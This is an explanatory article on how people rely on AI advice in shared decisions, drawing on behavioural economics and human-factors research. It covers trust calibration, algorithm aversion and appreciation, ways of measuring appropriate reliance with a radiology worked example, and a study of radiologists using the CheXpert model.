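# Human reliance on AI advice: using behavioural economics and user-experience research to design shared decisions

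## What reliance on AI advice is, and who has a hand in it

Reliance on AI advice is how a person uses a recommendation, prediction or warning from an AI system when that person makes the final decision. They may follow the advice, adjust it or reject it. Doctors, lenders, forensic examiners and recruiters now make decisions this way. An accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because they also depend on which advice people accept. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in aviation in the late 1980s, and economists and interface researchers have since joined them.

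Radiology is a convenient example, partly because about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Suppose a radiologist is checking a chest X-ray for signs of pneumonia. She has the image, the patient's history, her own experience and an AI system's finding, shown beside the image. She is the decision-maker, the person who sees the advice and makes the final decision. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, as she would if the system wrongly reported pneumonia and she accepted the finding. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong, as she would if the system correctly reported pneumonia and she stuck to her mistaken view that the lungs were clear. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right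 and rejecting it when it is wrong.

These definitions work better for yes-or-no verdicts than for probabilities. If the screen shows 80% and the patient turns out to be healthy, the system has not necessarily made a mistake, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. Economists call an AI assessment calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies. Judging how the radiologist uses a probability requires a different standard, the Bayesian benchmark described below.

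Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks the AI is and how reliable it is. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, calls the two kinds of mismatch overtrust and distrust. It also describes two finer properties of trust, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes better from worse performance. If a system's accuracy differs greatly between sharp and blurred images, a radiologist who trusts it about equally on both has poor resolution. Functional specificity is whether her trust attaches to particular functions. For example, she might believe the system on pneumonia but doubt it on rib fractures.

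Someone who knows how often a system is right must still judge which of its answers to accept. By a common rule of thumb, people should follow a system that is right 80% of the time in about 80% of cases, but Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that the rule doesn't specify which 80%. If such a system errs on 20 of 100 films, a radiologist who accepts its verdict on 80 films picked at random will, on average, accept 16 of the 20 errors and reject 16 correct verdicts.

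### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See separated the feeling of trust from the behaviour, though everyday speech uses "trust" for both. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In their model, which draws on social psychology, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts the automation may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour independently of trust.

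Recent experiments show gaps in both directions between people's trust in AI assistants and their reliance on them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback on an assistant that gave bad advice rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings and behaviour mostly moved together across the experiments, but people often did not act on evidence that their ratings reflected. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust in the system correlated moderately with following its recommendation (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Less trusting participants made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained that they had to check the system's claims because they did not trust it.

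Part of the remaining variation comes from how people see themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) compared the plans people submitted with the plans an AI had offered them. People who were more confident in the AI copied its plans more closely, while those who were more confident in their own planning copied less closely. Each association was independent of the other. Social comfort may matter too. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI even though they listed hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust it. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. This finding comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, which are better for discovering such a pattern than for estimating how common it is.

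High trust can also be undeserved. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes someone who trusts a system because it agrees with them, without ever assessing its advice. A developer's report that users trust a product is therefore little evidence of whether they use it well. Some economists also use "trust" to mean reliance itself. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control, and treats it as well placed only when the system's performance and safeguards warrant it.

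### What the two research traditions contribute

Behavioural economics compares people's decisions with a Bayesian benchmark, which is the decision someone would make if they correctly combined their own information with the AI's. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 10%, based on the patient's history and symptoms, and an AI system then either flags the film or doesn't. The system flags 90% of films with pneumonia and 10% of films without it. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 100 have pneumonia and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 who don't have pneumonia. Half of the flagged patients are ill, so a flag should raise her estimate from 10% to 50%.

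Someone who jumps to 90% has mistaken the system's hit rate for the probability of disease and forgotten how rare the disease was to begin with. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that much over-reliance is this error, known as base rate neglect. Their proposal is theoretical, with a prototype interface, and they report no test of it. Someone who moves only from 10% to 15% makes the opposite error, automation neglect, which means giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own. (Giving it too much is called automation bias.) In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professional radiologists and found automation neglect. They also found correlation neglect, meaning that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew. The sum above avoids correlation neglect only because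 the starting 10% came from the history and symptoms. If the radiologist had already studied the film, the system's flag would partly repeat what she had seen and should change her estimate less.

The benchmark lets a researcher judge a person's reasoning even when nobody will learn the right answer for years, as with a prediction about a new employee. But the researcher must know or estimate what the person making the prediction knew beforehand.

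Economists also ask what a person gains by being careful. Checking advice takes time and effort, so a radiologist with a long queue may accept a doubtful flag even if she understands the probabilities. Experiments can separately vary pay, information and the right to override the advice. Irlenbusch notes that this separates beliefs from preferences, because it can distinguish a person who rejects advice because she doubts it from one who simply wants to keep control. Laboratory experiments identify a mechanism cleanly, but because they are artificial, they often leave open how strongly it operates in a hospital.

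Human-factors research, the study of people working with machines, started from accidents. Lee and See describe pilots who failed to take over as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Researchers first attributed relying too much on machines to complacency, and calculated how often an attentive operator should check the instruments. Later work on flight crews introduced the term automation bias for using a machine's suggestion as a shortcut instead of looking for information.

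In 1997 the psychologist Parasuraman and the Honeywell engineer Riley organised the subject around the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would help, usually because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate tasks without due regard for the effect on human performance. The terms over-reliance and under-reliance developed from misuse and disuse, but they apply case by case, whereas the older terms mostly described how people treated a machine in general.

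User-experience research extends this work to screens and chat windows. It studies where people look, how they think the system works, and how presentation changes what they do. Its results have not always matched designers' intuitions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies as showing that explanations can raise reliance without improving the joint decision, and that interface steps that make people think before accepting advice may reduce over-reliance while requiring more effort.

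### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The field's best-known pair of terms comes from two papers published in the 2010s, which people often cite as if they contradicted each other. Both papers are about simple statistical models or averages, and they came out years before chatbots.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) start *Algorithm Aversion* from the observation that formulas predict better than people in most forecasting tasks, yet people often prefer the human forecaster. In their first study, 361 participants played the role of an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do. One group watched a statistical model forecast the results of 15 students, another made its own 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a control group did neither. All but the control group saw the true results as they went. Participants then chose whether the model or their own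 judgement would determine their bonus on ten further forecasts, which paid $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's true result.

The model was the better bet in all five studies. When the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Among those who saw both records, 610 of 741 had watched the model beat the human, and this group was still among the least willing to bet on it. In one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only people who had seen the model win. Seeing the model's errors consistently lowered confidence in the model, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one study. This quick loss of confidence in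 an algorithm after people see its mistakes is called algorithm aversion.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people respond differently to the same advice when its label changes. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the truth was 164), and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if told it came from other people. The same preference appeared in judgements about song rankings and romantic attraction. It was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. When choosing which estimate their bonus would depend on, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. A sample of US national security professionals discounted advice from both sources, and their forecasts with algorithmic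 advice were less accurate than those of lay people.

The results are compatible because Logg and colleagues measured reliance before anyone had seen the algorithm fail, whereas the aversion in the earlier paper set in afterwards. Dietvorst's control groups, which saw no record of the model's performance, either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent, which fits this reading. People can accept a system on the first day and abandon it after seeing its first errors, so a trial that ends on the first day will miss the change.

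People can also prefer an algorithm to a human adviser (algorithm appreciation) and still give its advice too little weight (automation neglect). In a further experiment that found both, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on 314 people's estimates. To be accurate, participants should have adopted its answer outright, but they moved about a third of the way towards it.

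Later reviews suggest that the question of whether people like or dislike algorithms is too general. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies. They found a modest preference for AI (d = 0.27, in standard deviations) where people saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and a larger aversion (d = −0.50) everywhere else. The preference was stronger in what people said than in what they did. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed two decades of consumer experiments and found a small average aversion (d = −0.21). It varied with the domain and the label, and they attribute it partly to how researchers study it.

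### Who controls what

The decision-maker's choice comes last in a series of choices by other people.

| Role | What they control |
|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its error rates, the threshold at which it raises an alarm, and usually the screen |
| Deploying organisation (here, the hospital) | Which cases receive AI advice, how much time staff have to check it, their training and incentives, and who may overrule the system |
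| Decision-maker | How much to check, and the final decision |
| Person affected (here, the patient) | Some of the information that goes in, and any challenge to the decision that rules allow |
| Explainability expert | Which explanations accompany the advice, and the checks and user tests behind them |
| Regulator | The duties that bind developers and organisations, and their enforcement |

Faults that appear in one row often start in another. In a clinic where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the same flagging system would correctly flag 9 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 99, so eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. If a radiologist starts to ignore the alarms, that looks like under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley traced this kind of disuse to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases without considering how rare the condition is. The developer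 can reduce the share of false alarms by changing the threshold, and the hospital can do so by choosing where to install the system, but giving the radiologist more training would not change it.

How responsibility is assigned also distorts reliance. Irlenbusch lists blame-shifting, defensive rejection and excessive conformity among the problems that arise when authority and accountability do not match. A hospital that disciplines doctors for overruling the AI, but never for following it, should expect doctors to follow it more often, regardless of how the interface is designed.

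The person affected by an AI tool may judge it quite differently from the person using it. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* contrasts a recruiter, who may see ranking résumés as an impersonal chore that AI does better, with applicants, who consider their applications very personal. Applicants who judge the tool's accuracy correctly may still object on grounds of dignity or because they want a human to answer for the outcome, and better trust calibration will not remove those objections.

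The European Union's AI Act addresses reliance on AI advice directly by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, but regulators also influence reliance indirectly through disclosure rules. In *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, the legal scholar Lobel (2023) argues that too much and too little trust are both policy problems, and warns that requiring disclosure of automation may itself create aversion. She cites an experiment in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although humans had written all of it. The experiment measured only ratings, and a doctor who gives advice a lower rating may still use it. Her warning gives regulators a reason to test the wording of a notice on the people who will read it, as a developer would test a screen.

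## Measuring whether people rely on the right advice

A radiologist who agrees with an AI system that a patient has pneumonia may have followed its advice, or she may have spotted the disease herself. To tell which, a researcher has to know what she would have decided without the system. In the standard procedure, she therefore studies the film and records a verdict, sees the AI's finding, and then records a final verdict. Psychologists first used this procedure, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people, and AI researchers later replaced the human adviser with an AI.

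The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that it doesn't distinguish people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it. The switching rate avoids this by counting how often people give up their first answer for the AI's. It makes most sense as a share of the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, since nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

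For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so her "weight of advice" is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Logg and colleagues found that people moved 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, which is a weight of 0.45.

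A high score on any of these measures could be good or bad, depending on the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that take this into account:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

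Both rates leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can then tell whose judgement the final answer reflects. A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some AI errors are random and people have no cue to detect them by.

### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each judge the same 100 films as showing pneumonia or not.

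| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right at first | 58 | 12 |
| Radiologist wrong at first | 22 | 8 |

On her own she gets 70 films right, and the AI gets 80. Both get the same 58 right, the AI alone gets another 22, and she alone gets another 12. With one screen design, she takes the AI's advice on 11 of the 22 and keeps her own answer on 6 of the 12, so her final score is 58 + 11 + 6 = 75. With a redesigned screen, she takes the AI's advice on 18 of the 22 but keeps her own answer on only 3 of the 12, and her score rises to 79.

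| Measure | Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 83% | 93% |
| Switching rate (of 34 disagreements) | 50% | 79% |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 82% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 79% |

The redesign improves accuracy even though over-reliance rose from 6 films to 9. Whether the hospital should adopt it depends on how harmful the errors are, because every error counts equally towards accuracy. If the three additional errors were missed pneumonias and the seven additional corrections only spared healthy patients a second scan, the original screen might be safer.

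Neither screen gets her to 80, the score she would reach by always following the AI. If she always picked the right side in a disagreement, she would score 92, missing only the 8 films that she and the AI both misjudged. To beat the AI, she has to overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. With the redesigned screen, she overrules it on 3 films it got wrong and 4 it got right, so she scores one film below the AI.

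All these totals assume that her answers don't change on the 66 films where she and the AI agreed from the start. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this condition Agreement. An odd explanation could break it by prompting a second look that reveals what both had missed, or by shaking her confidence in an answer that was right. Anyone running a real test has the final answers and can count such changes.

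Over-reliance figures from different studies are often not comparable. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways of scoring the same decisions. The traditional method considers only the advice and the final answer, so it would also count the 8 films that the person and the AI both misjudged. It would report 14 cases of over-reliance with the original screen, while Schemmer and colleagues' method would report 6. The third method, called technology dominance, uses odds ratios. Its terms can mislead readers, because it describes a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "beneficial over-reliance". According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, there is still little research on which method is valid across fields.

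### Following more often or choosing better

With the original screen, the radiologist took half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. On average, she would have done as well by tossing a coin whenever she and the AI disagreed. To see this, one has to compare how often she switched when the AI was right with how often she switched when it was wrong.

The same comparison leads to a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict took right advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore accepted wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as right advice, which means they mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong.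 The researchers had instead read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They took right advice 38.9% of the time and resisted wrong advice 69.5% of the time, so the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice widened from about 1.5 points to about 8. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the rise in accepted right advice was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and the group's final accuracy was not significantly better than its accuracy without the AI.

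In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). If people follow more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, they will make more right decisions as long as the AI is right in most cases where they disagree with it.

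The same level of reliance can also lead to very different results, which is why the 80% rule of thumb fails. In an example from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), an AI is right on seven of ten decisions, and someone who accepts seven of its recommendations could get as many as ten decisions right or as few as four.

### Measuring the two kinds of loss

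Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into a measure. They object to judging each case by how it turned out. If the AI was much more likely than the radiologist to be right about a film, following it was sensible even if it turned out to be wrong. Counting outcomes can also lead to contradictory conclusions. With the redesigned screen, the radiologist would have scored one point more by always following the AI, which suggests she relies on it too little. But she accepted nine wrong findings and rejected only four right ones, which suggests she relies on it too much.

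They solve this by applying the Bayesian benchmark to her choice between her own answer and the AI's. The imaginary rational decision-maker sees the film and both answers, and knows how often each is right about films of that kind, but not the correct answer for any particular film. The calculation needs four scores.

1. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Here it is 80.
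2. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. Suppose that 24 of the 34 disagreements concern sharp films, on which the AI is right 20 times, and 10 concern blurred films, on which the radiologist is right 8 times. The rational choice is to follow the AI on sharp films and the radiologist on blurred ones, which gives 58 + 20 + 8 = 86.
3. The third score is the best that a rational decision-maker could do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the radiologist did.
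4. The last is the radiologist's actual score.

Reliance loss, the drop from the second score to the third, comes from following the AI too much or too little overall. Discrimination loss, the drop from the third score to the fourth, comes from following the AI on the wrong films.

| | Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 86 | 86 |
| Best score at her rate of following | 81.3 | 84.2 |
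| Actual score | 75 | 79 |
| Reliance loss | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 6.3 | 5.2 |

So about three of the four points gained come from following the AI more often, and one from choosing better when to follow it. The radiologist still loses most from treating sharp and blurred films too much alike. A prompt that tells her when an image is blurred would address that, while a general message about the AI's accuracy probably wouldn't. (Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, 6 points here, so that they can compare studies with different tasks and payoffs.)

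The weak point of this method is that researchers have to estimate the benchmark. If every case is unique, as with written reviews, a naive calculation treats the imaginary decision-maker as able to learn the right answer to each one. In this example, the benchmark would become 92, both screens would show a reliance loss of 5, and the whole improvement would look like better discrimination. A more cautious method groups similar cases and checks the result on data held back from the calculation. Guo and colleagues used the naive method when they reanalysed three older experiments, then confirmed their conclusions with the cautious one.

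One of those experiments, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had encouraged over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less would hardly have helped.

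Another study, by Lai and Tan in 2019, used hotel reviews and an AI that was far better than the participants. The benchmark was barely higher than the AI's score, so even participants who chose perfectly could hardly have beaten the AI. This made the task a poor test of complementarity, meaning a person and an AI together doing better than either alone. A developer can use a small pilot to compare the benchmark with the AI's score before paying for a full trial.

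The measure assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often choose a value in between. A large discrimination loss could also mean either that people misjudge when the AI is right or that they misjudge when they themselves are right, and these problems call for different remedies.

### Finding the information people are not using

In later work, Guo and colleagues tried to identify which information would have improved the decisions. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) takes the decisions people made and calculates how much better a rational decision-maker who knew those decisions could do by also seeing one more piece of information, such as a lab result or the AI's prediction. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calls this gain agent-complementary information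 value, and uses it to measure both what an AI could add to people's decisions and what people could add to an AI's.

The 100 films show why it matters whose verdicts one starts from. The example assumes that errors follow the same pattern for ill and healthy patients. The radiologist's first verdicts score 70, and someone who also saw the AI's verdicts could score 80, so the AI adds 10. The AI's verdicts score 80 alone, and the radiologist's verdicts add nothing to them, because the AI is more likely to be right when the two disagree. The radiologist's verdicts add 6 if one also knows which films are blurred. A hospital that looked only at the two sets of verdicts might conclude that the radiologist was redundant.

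The 2024 paper suggests that designers use explanations to draw attention to information that is reflected in the AI's predictions but not in people's decisions. It also estimates how much useful information people's decisions contain that is missing from the recorded data, such as something a doctor noticed at the bedside. All of these values are upper limits, because they describe what an ideal decision-maker would gain. A busy radiologist may gain nothing from the same information.

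### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people what they think of an AI adviser is much easier than recording two answers for every case, but a set of investment experiments published in 2026 suggests that it can be misleading. HeadTopics' *ロンドン大学シティ研究* describes the three experiments, which Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, ran with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI. Then, in each of several rounds with real money at stake, they made an investment decision, received advice from one or the other at random, and could revise their decision.

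Most people preferred human advice, and those who distrusted AI preferred it most strongly, but human and AI advice changed their decisions by about the same amount. Advisers were assigned at random. If people had chosen their own, the AI's advice would have gone mainly to those who already liked it. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс, in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, reports that the researchers compared this result to learning styles, since someone may prefer watching videos and still learn more from a text. It also reports their warning that disliking AI does not protect people from its mistaken or biased advice. However, the experiments measured how much people changed their decisions, so people may still be better at spotting bad advice from one source than from the other.

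*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), an earlier set of three experiments with 1,176 people, found an even wider gap between preference and behaviour. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Stated preferences may therefore help predict whether people will open a tool, even if they are of little use in predicting what people will do with its advice.

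Trust questionnaires are somewhat more informative than questions about preference, as the moderate correlation in *Show me the evidence* suggests, but not enough to replace observing what people do. They are even less informative about whether people use the AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in that use.

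### What the two-answer procedure distorts

Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice changes how they behave. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first answer, which would make them look more resistant to advice than they normally are. They also note that in many jobs nobody makes an independent decision first, because the advice arrives with the case. The procedure can also conceal effort crowd-out, the fall in a person's own checking when AI advice is available. For example, a radiologist who must give her answer before seeing the AI's finding has to examine the image herself, a step she might be tempted to skip in her normal work.

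Guo and colleagues found signs of such a change in their third reanalysis. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the defendant's profile, while others had to make their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing which assessments to follow. If a developer tests a product with the two-answer procedure but sells a version that shows the advice immediately, the test results may not apply to the version sold.

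One alternative is to give the same cases to two groups, one without the AI and one with the advice on screen from the start, as in the real product. Schoeffer and colleagues' framework is for this second kind of data. It sorts decisions into right advice followed, right advice overridden, wrong advice followed and wrong advice overridden. Adding the first and last shares gives the final accuracy. Comparing the groups shows whether the AI helped on average, but not which individuals changed their minds, so the two rates Schemmer and colleagues proposed can't be calculated. Asking each person for an answer before and after the advice is better for studying how people respond to it, while comparing two groups is better for predicting what will happen in a hospital that shows the advice at once.

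### Where the measures fail

All these measures work only when there is a recognisable piece of advice and a moment when the person accepts or rejects it. A conversation with a chatbot may have neither. Suppose the radiologist discusses a difficult case with a chatbot. It gives arguments for two diagnoses without recommending either, she asks follow-up questions, and she settles on a third diagnosis, which she describes in the chatbot's words. Researchers would have no initial answer to compare with her final one, and no single recommendation that she could have accepted or rejected.

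Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switching rates fail here for several reasons. Influence builds up over many turns and can affect how a person frames a problem as well as what they conclude. A long answer can be partly right, and people may accept one sentence of it and reject the next. Questions about careers or relationships may have no right answer. Weight of advice works for numerical estimates but not for an essay or a plan.

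They recommend measuring several things at once. In writing or coding, researchers can count how many of the chatbot's words or suggestions end up in the finished work. When people look for information, researchers can record whether they open the sources and what they ask next. For personal advice, researchers can survey people about their wellbeing and their satisfaction with the decision.

Ibrahim and colleagues also want to define over-reliance by results, so that a person over-relies when they rely on the chatbot and don't get the outcome they wanted. This definition can be used where no answer key exists, but it brings back the problem Guo and colleagues identified. Someone who follows sensible career advice and then loses the job in a recession would count as having over-relied. Under-reliance is even harder to establish, because under this definition a researcher must show that the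 person would have succeeded only by using the chatbot. Researchers can test this for a group by randomly giving the chatbot to some people and not others, but they can't test it for any one person in the group.

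## Finding out why people misuse AI advice

A radiologist who keeps rejecting the AI's correct findings may underrate the AI or overrate herself. One who keeps accepting its wrong findings may be counting the same evidence twice, or may have stopped looking closely at the images. Discrimination loss measures how much these problems worsen her decisions but doesn't identify which one she has, and each needs a different remedy. Showing her the AI's track record helps only if she has misjudged the AI's accuracy. If she overrates herself, she needs feedback on her own accuracy, and if she counts evidence twice, she needs to know what evidence the AI's finding rests on. If she has stopped checking, the remedy is probably to change her workload or pay, or to give her an interface that slows her down.

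### How much weight people give the AI

The economist David Grether proposed a formula in 1980 that separates some of these causes. It uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a person should multiply her starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how many times as often that evidence turns up in ill patients as in healthy ones. In the earlier example, a flag was nine times as common on films with pneumonia as on films without it, so its likelihood ratio is 9 and it turns odds of 1 to 9 (10%) into 1 to 1 (50%).

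Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, and Grether put a weight on each part of the sum:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's finding)

The weight d is how much weight the person gives to her own information, and b is how much she gives to the AI's. Under Bayes' rule, both equal 1. If b is smaller than d, she shows automation neglect, and if it is larger, she shows automation bias. If b and d are equal but below 1, she balances the two sources properly, but her estimate is closer to 50% than it should be. When b is 0.5, she takes the square root of the AI's likelihood ratio, so a flag that should multiply her odds by 9 multiplies them by only 3.

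Researchers can't work out the weights from a single answer. Suppose the radiologist answers 90% after the flag, when she should answer 50%. She may have given the AI twice its proper weight (b = 2, d = 1), or she may have ignored the starting odds, which is base rate neglect (b = 1, d = 0). To find out which, researchers could show her a flagged patient whose starting probability is 50%. She would answer 99% if she doubles the AI's weight, and 90% again if she ignores the starting odds. Researchers therefore need many cases with different starting odds.

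Overconfidence may not show up in the formula's weights. Suppose that when the radiologist is 95% sure of pneumonia, she is right only 80% of the time. The AI then reports a clear film, with a likelihood ratio of 9 against pneumonia. She starts from odds of 19 to 1, correctly divides by 9 and arrives at 68%. If she had started from the 4 to 1 that her record justifies, she would have arrived at 31%. Both her weights are exactly 1, yet she keeps a diagnosis she should have dropped. To detect this, a researcher has to compare her unaided estimates with how often she is right. In one fact-checking experiment, people responded too little to an AI mainly because they overrated their own judgement, rather than because they underrated the AI.

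### Counting the same evidence twice

Both weights can also be 1 when the likelihood ratio is wrong. Suppose a patient has an even chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the film. The radiologist sees a cloudy patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, so she should put the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An AI system then flags the film because of the same patch. If the AI has detected nothing else, the flag repeats evidence she already has, and she should stay at 80%.

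| How she treats the AI's finding | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As a copy of what she has seen | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| As new evidence at half weight | 4 × √4 = 8 to 1 | 89% |
| As new evidence at full weight | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |

If the hospital starts treatment at 90%, a radiologist who counts the patch twice will treat a patient she would otherwise have waited to treat, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. If she gives the AI's advice half weight, she is still too sure but stays just below the threshold, because her automation neglect partly cancels her correlation neglect. A trainer who noticed only the half weight and taught her to take the AI more seriously would push her over the threshold.

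### What 227 radiologists did with an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues first released their radiology experiment in 2023 and revised the analysis in August 2026. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can change how a radiologist reads an X-ray. For example, a cloudy area is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but bleeding from a cancer becomes more likely if there was no cough.

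The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Because the model is old, the experiment is better evidence of how people combine information than of what radiology AI can do now. Before starting, participants read about the model's accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and learned that it used only the X-ray, not the patient's history. At the end, only 16% considered it inaccurate.

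Most participants saw each patient once. The researchers used two further designs to observe the same person judging the same patient with and without the AI. In one, 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the other, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. For each possible finding, participants used a slider to give a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

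The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a standard measure, the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a patient without it. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, came no closer to the right answer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

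The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped when it gave a condition a probability near zero but did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident that the patient was healthy. With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but in a 2026 analysis Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

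Several explanations don't fit these results. The radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI, so they weren't putting in less effort. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to how the AI affected them. They also revised their estimates downwards when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which they wouldn't have done if fear of being sued had made them unwilling to rule anything out.

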